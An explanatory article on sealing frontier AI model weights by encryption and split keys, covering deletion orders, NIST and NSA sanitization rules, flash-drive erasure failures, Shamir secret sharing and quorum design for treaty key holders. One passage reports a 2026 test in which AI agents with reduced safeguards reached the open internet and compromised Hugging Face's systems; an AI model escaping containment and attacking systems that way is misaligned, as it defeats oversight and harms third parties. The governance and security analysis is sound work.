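# Cryptographic Erasure and Split-Key Custody of Frontier Model Weights

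## What it means to lock weights away instead of deleting them

Split-key custody of model weights is a proposed way for states or companies that distrust each other to put an AI model out of use without destroying it. They would keep the model only as an encrypted file and divide the decryption key among several rival parties, so that none of them could open the file alone. If they later wanted to eliminate the model permanently, they would destroy enough of the key that nobody could ever decrypt the file. This is called cryptographic erasure. Split-key custody matters to any agreement that limits AI capabilities, because some models will probably already exceed the limit when the agreement takes effect.

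### The weights file

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. The weights store what the model has learned, and the program that runs them is short by comparison.

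Developers store model weights as an ordinary file. A trillion numbers at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives about that size for the leading openly released models. A copy of the file is exactly as good as the original, and the original shows no sign of having been copied. Arms control has mostly dealt with objects that can't be duplicated this way. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the warships that each power had to scrap, and no power could keep a ship by copying it before scrapping it.

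Producing the weights file also accounts for most of a frontier model's expense. By Barnett's figures, training a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes a single cluster of a few. Anyone who obtains the weights can therefore run the model without going through the expensive and conspicuous process of training it.

### Which models are over the limit

The easiest limit to write down is a cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to produce the weights. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring of those above 10^22. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly two years of continuous use to reach 10^24 FLOP. Large developers passed that limit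 some time ago. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate of about 30 above 10^25, the first of which was GPT-4.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability, but they use compute as a stand-in because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. That reason is weaker for existing models, which evaluators can test, although better prompting may later reveal abilities the tests missed. A fixed compute limit also allows more capable models over time. On the historical trend they use, the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, so after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what once took nine times as much. Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold a year. A treaty body would have to lower the limit from time to time, and if it applied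 the new limit to existing models, each cut could put some lawfully trained models over it.

OpenAI took the other route at the end of November 2026. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, written with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under the plan, the laboratories would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up. They would still need a way to measure capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested several measurements, including pretraining loss, which is a score for how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of its training.

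Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Developers could also game a limit on loss, or get around it by shifting their effort into reinforcement learning.

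Limits of this kind are supposed to rise over time, whatever measure they use. A model that exceeds the limit this year may fall within it in three years, once safeguards have improved enough, so it is harder to justify destroying the model permanently.

### Using, deleting or sequestering a model

The parties to an agreement can let the owner of an over-threshold model (the developer or state that trained it) keep running it under supervision, order the owner to delete it, or sequester it. Sequestering a model means keeping its weights but making them unusable without the consent of several parties.

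None of the fifteen articles in MIRI's draft provides for deleting or sealing existing weights. Older models may keep running, but any further training must stay below 10^23 FLOP. The commentary lists running existing versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use of monitored chips. Part of the reason for leaving existing weights alone is that developers have already published the weights of many of these models, and nobody can recall them.

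Under the draft agreement, a government that discovers an illegal training run must halt and report it, and the run may resume only with approval, but no rule covers the partly trained weights. A state that withdraws must give up or disable its large chip clusters and other "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI means artificial superintelligence). That phrase might cover weights, but the only example in the text is chip-making equipment.

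Scher and colleagues could be lenient because, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. They accept that a model that is dangerous to run would also need controls on its use. Their judgement of existing models soon became dated. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a test at OpenAI in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents, running with reduced safeguards, found a way onto the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

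Supervised use gets expensive once a model is dangerous to run. Barnett describes two methods. Monitors could look for forbidden work, such as weapons research, or verify that chips run only approved models. Either way, they would have to cover every cluster big enough to run the dangerous model, including small ones. Barnett concludes that not training such models would cost far less, but this doesn't help with a model that already exists.

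### How deletion orders work today

American regulators already order companies to delete models, a remedy commentators call algorithmic disgorgement. The photo app company Everalbum collected its users' pictures without proper consent and trained a face-recognition model on them. Deleting only the pictures would have left the company with the model, so in 2021 the Federal Trade Commission gave it ninety days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from users' biometric data. A 2024 order also required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models derived from customers' images, and barred it from using facial recognition in its shops for five years.

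Perez points out that under both orders, the Commission relies on the firm to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it has deleted the models. An outsider cannot readily confirm a deletion, because a firm can copy weights quickly and train a copy further until it is hard to recognise. Perez thinks an agency with continuing supervision might learn to check, but a court that issues a single order probably could not.

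A certificate of deletion may be good enough from a pharmacy chain, because a false one is a crime and the model was never worth much compared with the business. But a government told to delete its most capable model would be giving up something far more valuable, and no prosecutor can charge a rival state with perjury if its certificate is false.

A hidden copy of the weights defeats sealing just as it defeats deletion, so the case for sealing has to rest on something else.

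### Reasons to keep the weights, and the reason not to

The main argument for locking weights away instead of deleting them is that the parties may want to change their minds. Scher and colleagues intend their halt to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest conditions for lifting it, including a years-long record of solved problems in alignment, the field that works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If those conditions are met, sealed weights can still be opened.

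Copyright law raises the same choice. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of how copyright applies to generative AI, contrasts deleting an infringing model with storing it until the law changes or the copyright owners grant a licence. It treats deletion as an exceptionally harsh remedy, because deletion wastes all the compute used in training and adds little to a permanent ban on use except irreversibility. Courts can also impound infringing copies during a case, which is loosely similar to sequestration. Aviation offers a closer parallel. After the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, the fleet stood idle, rather than being scrapped, until a software change, new training and recertification had dealt with the fault. Perez observes that AI governance has no counterpart to this sequence of halt, repair and conditional return.

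Another reason to keep weights is safety research. Scientists need a very capable model to test whether a safety method works on such models, and under a training limit they may not be allowed to train a new one. They could use a sealed model instead, opened briefly under supervision. How useful this is depends on whether anyone can run such a model safely, even in a laboratory.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A deletion order would force it to break that promise. It could still keep the promise under a sealing order, though it would no longer have sole control over the weights.

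One objection to locking weights away is that somebody can use them again. A state that wants a truly deleted model back must retrain it on thousands of chips, which other states have some chance of noticing, whereas a state that wants to recover sealed weights needs only the key and a small cluster.

Sealing weights may also encourage bad behaviour beforehand. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI training that infringes copyright, argues that a firm has every reason to infringe again if it must give up only the source files and may keep the capability it gained. Under a treaty, an owner might likewise hurry to finish one last enormous model before the limits apply, expecting to get it back one day. This objection is weaker if the owner cannot open the weights without its rivals and the rivals can destroy the key. It seems decisive for a model that nobody expects ever to run safely. In that case,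 the sensible course is to seal the weights only as a step towards destroying them, if at all.

### The design in outline

Encryption uses a key to scramble a file into ciphertext. The key for the weights, called the data key, is a random string of typically 256 ones and zeros, or 32 bytes. Anyone who has it can turn the ciphertext back into the exact original, while the file is useless to anyone who would have to search through about 10^77 possible keys. Custodians can therefore control access to a terabyte of weights by guarding the 32-byte key.

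The 32-byte key can be split among several parties, called key holders. Each receives a key share, which reveals nothing about the key on its own. A fixed number of shares, called the opening quorum, is needed to recover the key. With five key holders and a quorum of three, any three holders can open the weights. If any three destroy their shares, the remaining two are too few to recover the key, and it is lost for good. The blocking number is the smallest number of shares whose destruction makes the key unrecoverable. For a quorum of t out of n key holders, it is n − t + 1, which is also three in this example.

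From start to finish the design runs roughly like this:

1. The parties settle which models are over the limit, and each owner declares every place where it keeps their weights, including backups and the checkpoints (intermediate versions) that it saved during training.
2. Machines that all the parties have inspected generate a fresh data key and encrypt the weights with it.
3. The same machines split the key, pass one share to each key holder and wipe the key itself.
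4. The owner wipes every plaintext copy, meaning every usable, unencrypted copy of the weights, and inspectors try to satisfy themselves that none is left.
5. The parties store the ciphertext, for decades if necessary. Extra copies of it do no harm as long as the encryption holds.
6. Eventually a quorum contributes its shares and opens the weights, or enough key holders destroy their shares to put the key beyond recovery.

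The mathematics behind steps 2 and 3 is old and well understood. The design is most likely to fail at step 4, because encrypting a file does nothing to copies made earlier.

### Who might cheat

Unlike most encryption, which protects a file from strangers, the encryption here is meant to keep out the weights' owner. The owner is the party most likely to cheat because it has the most to gain from a secret copy and the best opportunity to make one. It paid for the model and knows what it can do. It also ran the machines that produced the weights, and ordinary training spreads copies over many chips and saves checkpoints along the way. Barnett regards verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem and notes that a developer would find it much easier than an outsider to extract weights, even from secure hardware.

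The design has to assume an owner with the resources of a state, physical control of the building, and months or years of access to the plaintext before any inspector arrived. The key holders are a lesser concern, but enough of them might collude to open the weights early or destroy their shares out of spite. Outside thieves are the least concern, because after sealing they can steal only ciphertext.

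### How far the idea has come

No agreement has adopted such a scheme. The nearest published proposal is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought research note by the philosopher William MacAskill. AGI here means a system able to do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The joint project would encrypt its model weights and distribute the parts among the founding countries, two thirds of which would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. This is meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has succeeded, so the threat model is similar in that the lock restrains the strongest insider.

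The proposal takes up a few lines of the note and applies only "if technically feasible". MacAskill presents the note as work in progress from a line of research he does not plan to pursue. The proposal also concerns models in active use, whereas sequestration is for models that an agreement has ruled out. The suggested founders are the United States and eight friendly countries, with China invited only as an ordinary member, so allies would hold the parts.

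Scher and colleagues apply the same principle of shared consent among real rivals to chips instead of weights. In their notes on withdrawal, they suggest that American and Chinese officials could install mutual kill switches in each other's chip clusters, or that new chips could carry locks that let them keep running only with approval from several parties.

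## Erasing data by destroying its key

Companies and government agencies already use cryptographic erasure to clear storage devices before they reuse, sell or recycle them. A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything a computer writes to it and stores the key where the user cannot read it. To erase the drive, the owner sends a command that overwrites the key. The encrypted data stays on the drive, but nobody can decrypt it.

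The method is popular because it is fast. Overwriting a whole drive takes longer on larger drives, while overwriting a key takes a fraction of a second on a drive of any size. The method also works without physical access to the drives. A company that rents cloud storage has no such access, so destroying the key may be its only way to erase its files, as Chandramouli and Hibbard note in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025).

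### The conditions in the NIST guide

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) circulated a draft of its guide to sanitizing devices in July 2025 and published the final version, SP 800-88 Rev. 2 by Chandramouli and Hibbard, that September. The guide defines sanitizing a device as making access to its data "infeasible for a given level of effort", and it describes three methods. Clearing a device stops someone with ordinary software from recovering the data. Purging also defeats the laboratory techniques available to a state, and can leave the device reusable. Destroying gives the same protection as purging but makes the device unusable. NIST classes cryptographic erasure as purging, so it considers the method adequate against laboratory recovery if the user meets certain conditions.

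Cryptographic erasure requires strong encryption, because an attacker without the key can still try to break the cipher or guess the key. BitRaser, a seller of erasure software, summarises the final version as requiring at least 128 bits of security, which the 256-bit data key for sealed weights would exceed. The key must also come from a good source of random numbers, because overwriting a predictable key doesn't stop an attacker from guessing it.

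For model weights, the most important rule is that cryptographic erasure protects only data the owner encrypted before storing it. In the July draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard tell users not to rely on it if they turned encryption on after putting sensitive data on the device, unless they sanitized the device in between. They give the same advice if nobody knows whether this happened. According to BitRaser, the final version also requires another method for any plaintext on the device.

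The user must then destroy every key that could be used to recover the data. Many systems encrypt the data key with a second key, called a wrapping key. Destroying the wrapping key is enough, provided no unwrapped copy of the data key survives. A system may instead compute its data key from another secret, called a derivation key, and anyone who keeps that secret can recompute the data key. NIST's announcement of the final version lists guidance to "expand the types of cryptographic keys that may be used" for cryptographic erasure. It also refers users to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, for zeroization, which means overwriting a key with zeros, ones or random data so that nobody can recover it.

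Strong encryption can fail to protect data if the product is badly made. Federal agencies must therefore use encryption modules that have passed the government's FIPS 140 tests, and the July draft lists ten points that buyers should settle with the manufacturer. One is how the drive responds when an error interrupts the erasure. In the draft's sample answer, a hypothetical drive that finds a defect where a key is stored tries to rewrite that spot, continues the erasure, and reports success if everything else worked. The damaged spot might still hold a readable key.

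NIST also expects the user to keep a certificate of sanitization that lists the device's serial number, the method and tool, and the name of the person who checked the result. For cryptographic erasure, BitRaser adds the encryption settings and how keys and errors were handled.

The July draft warns against trusting cryptographic erasure if the keys have been backed up or placed in escrow (left with a third party), unless the organisation is highly confident about how and where those copies were stored. NIST says the final version aims to "clarify when the use of externally managed keys is potentially acceptable".

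### How erasure has failed on real drives

Most modern drives use flash memory, which cannot overwrite data in place. When a computer changes a file, the drive writes the new version elsewhere and keeps the old one until it needs the space. Flash drives also contain more memory than their listed capacity, which leaves extra room for old copies. Ordinary read and write commands cannot reach these copies directly, although many drives have a built-in erase command that is supposed to clear them.

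In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues measured how well owners could erase these drives. They filled each drive with a recognisable pattern, erased it, took the drive apart and read its memory chips directly. Their reading equipment cost $1,000, and they thought a $200 version would be enough. In a separate test with 1,000 small files, they found up to 16 stale copies of a single file.

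Eight of the twelve drives the researchers tested offered the standard built-in erase command, and four carried it out reliably. Two others erased their data only if their firmware had recently been reset, and otherwise reported that the command had failed. Another drive reported success but had erased nothing, and the researchers could still open its file system. Repeated overwriting worked better. Two passes were usually enough, but one drive still held about a gigabyte of the old data after twenty.

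The eighth drive encrypted its contents, and Wei and colleagues could not tell whether it had destroyed its key. A chip full of ciphertext looks the same whether the key is gone or a copy survives somewhere. Wei and colleagues wanted manufacturers to build erase commands whose results users could verify, and noted that the trend towards encrypted drives was making this harder. Successful cryptographic erasure leaves the encrypted data in place, so an inspector cannot confirm it by checking that the data is gone.

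In a later study of encrypted drives, *Self-encrypting deception* (2019), Meijer and van Gastel reverse-engineered the firmware of drives from three manufacturers that made about 60% of the solid-state drives sold between 2014 and 2018. On many models, they could recover all the data without a password or any other secret. One cause was that the key did not depend on the user's password. The drive stored everything needed to decrypt the data, and the password only controlled whether the drive would use it. Microsoft's BitLocker made the problem worse because, by default, it used the drive's encryption instead of its own whenever the drive offered it.

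These are mostly failures to lock data rather than to erase it. If a drive stores its key carelessly but actually overwrites it on command, the data is still gone. But some of the pitfalls that Meijer and van Gastel describe also affect erasure. A flash drive may write a new, protected version of its key to a different location and leave the unprotected one behind. A drive entering a power-saving mode may save its working memory, including the key, to permanent storage. A poor random number generator may produce a key that somebody can guess later.

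The manufacturers confirmed the problems and prepared fixes for models they still supported. In a statement published by the vulnerability coordinator CERT/CC, Seagate said its encrypted drives had certified protections against these attacks. The studies therefore don't measure how often a drive on sale today would fail, but they show that the failures were hard to find. Official compliance tests send a drive a series of commands and check its responses, and a drive with a badly protected key can still give the correct responses. Both teams found the faults only by bypassing the drive's normal interface.

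An agreement on model weights could avoid relying on any drive's built-in encryption by having the sealing machines encrypt the weights file themselves and store the result on ordinary drives. The data key and its shares would still have to be stored in some physical memory, and a key written to flash could leave stale copies there like any other file.

### What the NSA accepts for classified drives

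The US National Security Agency (NSA) has stricter rules for its own storage devices. Its *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) requires staff and contractors disposing of a solid-state drive to disintegrate it in an approved machine or burn it above 500°C. They may demagnetise an ordinary hard disk, but must then bend its platters. They must incinerate the newest type of hard disk, which uses heat to record data.

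Under the manual, destroying the key is not enough on its own to sanitize a drive. The manual does not list it as a method for any kind of drive. It also would not meet the manual's definition of sanitization, which requires that the device no longer work, because a drive that has lost its key still works. The manual does allow additional methods from NSA's lists of evaluated products, but those lists cover equipment such as shredders, disintegrators and demagnetisers.

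The Defense Department is similarly strict about overwriting. A checklist on STIG Viewer's *Classified Material Destruction* (2025) states that overwriting a classified drive cannot declassify it, and that clearing it only allows staff to reuse it in the same classified environment. The NIST guide does not apply to national security systems without special approval.

This is weaker evidence against cryptographic erasure than it may seem. Governments routinely send encrypted secrets over networks that their adversaries can record, so they trust good encryption to protect them. But a drive is cheap compared with the secrets on it, and an agency that can also burn the drive has little reason to accept even a small risk by relying on key destruction alone.

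Key holders under a treaty could take the same attitude. A key share is only about as long as the key, so a holder could keep it on one small device and eventually burn the device, which would meet NSA's standard for the share. The parties could also burn the known copies of the ciphertext, but any other copies the owner had made would stay unreadable only as long as the cipher remained unbroken.

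### When the owner wants to keep the data

The NIST guide is for organisations that want to erase their own data. They fear that outsiders, from a curious employee to a foreign laboratory, will recover it from a discarded device. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that the organisation can identify where its sensitive information is, and warn that it will probably lose control of some of that information if it cannot. An organisation that wants its data erased would suffer from a leak, so it has good reason to search thoroughly, buy a sound product and report a failed erasure.

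The owner of an over-threshold model may want it to survive erasure. A forgotten backup, or a stale copy of the key in flash memory, could let the owner keep the model, and it might choose a drive with a known fault for that reason. The sample answers in the NIST draft would reassure a hospital about a drive it had bought, but a rival state should give them no more weight than a certificate of deletion if the owner's own engineers wrote them.

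The weights will also have been in plaintext long before anyone seals them, and NIST advises against relying on cryptographic erasure for the drives that held that plaintext.

### What an inspector could check

An inspector could check the strength of the cipher quite easily. The parties would agree on a published cipher, encrypt a test file on the sealing machine with a known key, and each compare the output with that of their own software. The origin of the real key is harder to check. The owner could rig the random number generator to produce only a trillion different keys. Each key would still look like 256 random bits and pass the usual statistical tests, yet the owner could try all trillion on a single computer within a day. Inspectors would have to examine the generator itself, or mix in random numbers from every party so that no single party could predict the result.

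Treaty inspectors cannot fully verify compliance with the rule that data be encrypted before storage. For drives that the owner declares, the parties can write the ciphertext to new drives and burn the old ones, as NSA would. Working memory is easier to clear, because NSA accepts that the common types are clean an hour after someone cuts all power, including any backup batteries. But no inspection of declared equipment can establish that the owner has no other plaintext copy. NIST advises against cryptographic erasure when nobody knows what happened before encryption, which will be the normal case for an inspector facing a secretive state.

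There is also no general way to verify that someone has destroyed every copy of a key. An inspector can watch a device burn without knowing whether its holder copied the contents beforehand. The treaty design has two advantages over an ordinary storage system. First, the data key can be purely random, so that no one can recompute it from a derivation key, and inspectors can confirm this by reading the software. Second, the parties don't need to account for every share. If the blocking number of holders destroy every copy of their shares, the key can't be reconstructed, even if the other holders cheat. The owner's rivals have good reason to destroy theirs.

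Inspectors can partly check the quality of the implementation, at some expense. A rival state is unlikely to accept an American certificate for the encryption module, and the drive studies suggest that it shouldn't rely on any compliance test alone. Inspectors would need to take machines apart, as the researchers did. This is more practical than for ordinary drives, because the parties need only a few sealing machines and can build them to a simple design. They could order more than they need, pick some at random to dismantle, and use the rest. When Chandramouli and Hibbard concede that it "may be difficult or impossible for users to know" how a drive carries out an erasure, they have in mind buyers who depend on the manufacturer's word.

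Sanitization records are easy to inspect, but they prove less than they appear to. If inspectors log the serial number of every device that enters the sealing room and watch each one leave or burn, they will have a reliable account of what happened in that room. But an account of all the owner's devices would be only as complete as the owner's list of them. The NIST draft acknowledges a similar weakness in ordinary use. If an organisation loses track of devices before they reach the sanitization site, its certificates for the devices it did sanitize don't account for the missing ones.

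Keys held outside the device are an awkward exception in NIST's guidance, but split-key custody under a treaty depends on them. An ordinary owner worries that an escrow agent may still have a copy of the key after the erasure. In split-key custody, the owner's rivals want outside parties to hold the key because it must be kept from the owner. NIST's test of high confidence in how those parties store the key still applies, but no single inspector can apply it for everyone. Each key holder can be sure only of its own share and has to judge how far to trust the others.

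## Who can open the weights and who can destroy them when the key is split

Split-key custody needs shares that are useless until enough of them are combined. Pieces of the key itself don't meet this requirement. If the parties cut the 256-bit data key into four 64-bit pieces and gave one to each of four rivals, any three could pool their 192 bits and would have only 64 left to guess, which a state with enough computers could do.

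Mechanical locks can do this, but clumsily. In a problem from a 1968 combinatorics textbook, eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. They would need 462 locks, one for each possible group of five, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir (1979) began *How to Share a Secret* with this puzzle and replaced the locks with a short calculation.

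### Hiding a key in a line

Two points determine a straight line, but many lines pass through any single point. Shamir's scheme uses this fact to hide a number. For a quorum of two out of three, whoever creates the shares draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, and gives each holder a different point on the line. Any two holders can redraw the line and find the secret number where it crosses the axis.

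The scheme uses whole numbers that wrap round, like the hours on a clock. Suppose there are 17 of them, from 0 to 16, so that 17 becomes 0 and 21 becomes 4. (The size must be a prime number, or division would not always work.) Let the secret be 11 and the random slope be 5. The line is then f(x) = 11 + 5x, and the three shares are:

- f(1) = 16
- f(2) = 21, which wraps round to 4
- f(3) = 26, which wraps round to 9

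The first two holders recover the secret by subtraction. The value goes from 16 at x = 1 to 4 at x = 2, a change of −12, which equals 5 when numbers wrap at 17. The slope is therefore 5, and going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the secret, 16 − 5 = 11.

The first holder alone knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 16. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 16, 1 with a slope of 15, and so on up to 16 with a slope of 0, so each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope. Because the slope is random, all 17 secrets remain equally likely, and the holder knows no more about the secret than someone without a share.

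Larger quorums use curves instead of lines. For a quorum of t, the formula contains the secret and t − 1 random coefficients, so three out of five uses a parabola and six out of nine uses a curve with terms up to x^5. Shamir proved that any t shares determine the curve, while t − 1 shares leave exactly one possible curve for each possible secret. For a real data key, the parties can do the arithmetic modulo a prime above 2^256, or cut the key into short blocks and split each block into shares separately. A holder with only t − 1 shares learns nothing about the key from them, regardless of computing power or mathematical skill, but can still try every possible key on the ciphertext, as could a thief with no shares.

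### A veto on opening is a power to destroy

Suppose a quorum of t of the n shares can open the weights. The blocking number is then n − t + 1, because destroying that many shares leaves one too few to open them. With five holders, raising the quorum from three to five lowers the blocking number from three to one. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so for a given number of holders, making the weights harder to open also makes them easier to destroy.

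Shamir recommended his scheme for groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", and pointed out that the right threshold t and number of shares n let a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block it. One of his examples was a company that signs its cheques with a digital key. Executives who refuse to sign a cheque can change their minds later. Holders of the key to sealed weights can also refuse, but if they destroy their shares, no later majority can reverse the decision. Any agreement that lets a group of holders veto opening the weights therefore also lets that group erase them permanently.

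The same threshold determines how many holders can cheat without undoing an erasure. If all n holders claim to have destroyed their shares, the key is gone as long as no more than t − 1 of them kept a copy, and nobody needs to know which ones. With a quorum of six out of nine, the key would still be gone if five governments cheated.

If all n shares are needed to rebuild the key, one honest holder is enough to make the weights permanently unreadable. A government that holds a share can do this alone by destroying it, because any shares the others have secretly kept are then useless. The main advantage over an ordinary deletion order is that destruction depends on trusting the owner's rivals rather than the owner. The owner could safely hold one of the shares.

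This guarantee assumes that the parties know how many shares exist. Shamir saw an advantage in being able to issue new shares without changing the old ones, for instance when a company hires another executive. Under a treaty, an owner that had secretly kept a few extra shares would need fewer partners to open the weights, so the parties have to control how the shares are created.

### MacAskill's nine founders

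Under MacAskill's proposal in the Forethought note, two thirds of the nine founding countries must agree to any decryption, so it takes six countries to approve it and four to block it. A footnote in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests splitting the key with Shamir's scheme or a similar method. The United States would need five partners to open the weights, as MacAskill intends, and three to erase them.

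However, the partners could open the weights without the United States. The other eight founders are Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and any six of them are enough for a quorum. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 do not include the United States.

This conflicts with the project's voting rule. Votes are allocated by investment, and the United States has 52% of them. Releasing a model's weights and deploying a model are both major decisions, which require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore vote down a proposal, and six of its partners could still carry it out. They would need only a small cluster of chips to run the model. Forethought's version of the project gives every founder's leaders kill switches for the shared data centres, but these would not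 work on a cluster elsewhere.

There is also a mismatch in the other direction. The other eight founders have 15% of the equity between them, so all nine together have 67%, barely two thirds. If the eight have equal stakes, the United States and five partners could open the weights with about 61% of the equity behind them. (Companies may buy equity but cannot vote, so the exact voting shares would depend on who bought the rest.)

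MacAskill thinks the United States might refuse even the shared kill switches. It would presumably be more reluctant to accept a lock that its partners could open over its objection.

### Weighted and combined quorums

The simplest fix is to give some holders more than one share. Shamir imagined a company with a quorum of three, whose president holds three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one. *Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing* (2019) gives the example of a vault with a quorum of five, where the company's owner has five shares, each manager three and each shift leader one. The owner alone, two managers, or one manager and two shift leaders can open the vault.

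Suppose MacAskill's founders want to require agreement from six members, always including the United States. Each of the other eight members gets one share, and the United States gets w. The United States should need exactly five partners to reach the quorum, so the quorum must be w + 5 shares. The other eight must not be able to reach it on their own, so w + 5 must be more than 8. The smallest whole number that works is w = 4. The United States then holds four of twelve shares, and the quorum is nine. The blocking number is 12 − 9 + 1 = 4, so any four of the other members can still erase the weights, and the United States can now do so alone.

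This gives the United States its veto but does not reproduce the vote by investment. To enforce both parts of the voting rule, the parties can first break the key into two numbers by picking one at random and subtracting it from the key to get the other, wrapping round as before. In the small example, 11 might become 3 and 8. Adding the two numbers recovers the key, but neither reveals anything about it alone. The parties share the first number among the nine founders with a quorum of six, and the second among the voting countries in proportion to investment, with a quorum of two thirds. Nobody can decrypt the weights until the holders meet both quorums.

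Sharing in proportion to investment takes many shares. To divide 15% equally among eight founders, the parties would need 800 shares, of which the United States would hold 416. *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (2025) describes a more compact method, in which each party gets a single number whose length depends on its weight. Groups that reach an upper limit can recover the secret, groups below a lower limit should learn nothing, and groups in between have no defined status. A treaty should not leave any group's powers undefined, and the parties don't need to save space, since 416 shares of 32 bytes take up 13 kilobytes. Investors would buy their stakes in stages, so the parties would have to issue new shares whenever the percentages changed, which would be a bigger nuisance than storing them.

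A worldwide limit on AI would need China as a key holder, and neither China nor the United States is likely to accept a scheme that lets the other open the weights without its consent. If seven other countries also held keys, the rule could be that opening the weights requires both powers and at least four of the seven. By the same reasoning as before, each power would hold four shares and each other country one, with a quorum of 12 out of 15. Without China, the United States and all seven others have only 11 shares, and the two powers with only three others also have 11. The blocking number is again four, so either power can erase the weights alone, as can any four of the other countries together.

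The parties could get the same result by splitting the key into three numbers that add up to it. One would go to the United States and one to China, and the seven other countries would share the third so that any four of them could reconstruct it. This version is probably better, because officials can easily see which holders are indispensable.

Giving some countries more key shares than others cannot produce every sensible rule. For example, two rival blocs, one made up of countries A1, A2 and A3 and the other of C1, C2 and C3, might require at least two countries from each bloc to agree before the weights can be opened. The groups A1-A2-C1-C2 and A1-A3-C1-C3 could then open the weights, but A1-A2-A3-C1 and A1-C1-C2-C3 could not. Each pair of groups counts A1 and C1 twice and every other country once, so both pairs have the same total number of shares. If both permitted groups had enough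 shares to meet the quorum, at least one of the forbidden groups would too. The parties could instead split the key into two numbers, both needed to rebuild it, and share one within each bloc so that any two of its three countries can recover that number.

Benaloh and Leichter's *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions* gives a smaller example that weighting also cannot handle. A and B together can recover the secret, and so can C and D. Destroying only A's share does not erase the weights, because C and D can still open them, so someone in each pair has to destroy a share. The paper also presents general methods for building a scheme to fit any such rule. Under any of these rules, erasure works unless the holders who secretly kept their shares could together open the weights.

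### The election that nobody could count

In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the main cryptography conferences, discovered a drawback of requiring every share. It was electing three directors and four officers, and voting ran from 17 October to 16 November (IACR, 2025). The association used Helios, an online system that counts votes while they are still encrypted, so the trustees need to decrypt only the totals.

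The three members of the election committee each held a private key, and Helios needed all three keys to decrypt the result. This was meant to stop any two members from colluding to read the votes. When one member lost a key, the other two keys were intact but could not decrypt the result. Gutmann (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, forwarded the association's statement to a cryptography mailing list. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said it was technically impossible to obtain the result.

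The association began a second election on 21 November, and voting closed on 20 December. According to heise online's *WTF*, a news report on the failure, the association lowered the quorum to two out of three and promised a clear procedure for handling keys. Moti Yung, who had lost the key, resigned as trustee.

*REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, had already pointed out that Helios's arrangement was more fragile than a single key, because losing any one trustee's key would prevent a count. Helios did not support smaller quorums, as *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2025) noted. *REACTIVE* described a simple workaround in which three trustees sit at a table and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left, so that any two of them together have all three keys.

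Under the new quorum, any two trustees could collude to read the votes, which the old quorum was supposed to prevent. A reader pointed this out in a comment on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, and another suggested requiring three out of five trustees instead. With that quorum, no two trustees could have read the votes on their own, and the association could have lost two keys and still counted them.

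The IACR had to hold another month of voting to recover from its failure. If the same failure happened with sealed weights, the owner would have to train the model again, which the agreement would probably forbid.

Allied governments could also secretly exchange copies of their shares. If two of the three holders do this, either of them can open the weights with the third, even though the treaty requires all three. A government that has never let anyone copy its share keeps its veto over opening the weights.

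### The odds of loss and theft

Suppose each holder independently has a 5% chance of losing its share. With a quorum of three out of three, the key survives only if all three shares do, so the chance of losing it is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. With two out of three, the key is lost only if at least two holders lose their shares, which has a 0.7% chance. With six out of nine, at least four holders must lose their shares, which has a 0.06% chance.

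The risk of theft, by contrast, falls as the quorum grows, because thieves must steal that many shares. If each share also has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that thieves get the key is 0.7% at two out of three, 0.0125% at three out of three and about 0.0001% at six out of nine. The table adds the other rules discussed above and, for comparison, a single holder with the whole key. A country with four shares is assumed to keep them together, so it loses all or none.

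| Who must agree | Chance of losing the key | Chance that thieves can recover it |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 5% | 1 in 20 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 1 in 138 |
| 3 of 3 | 14.3% | 1 in 8,000 |
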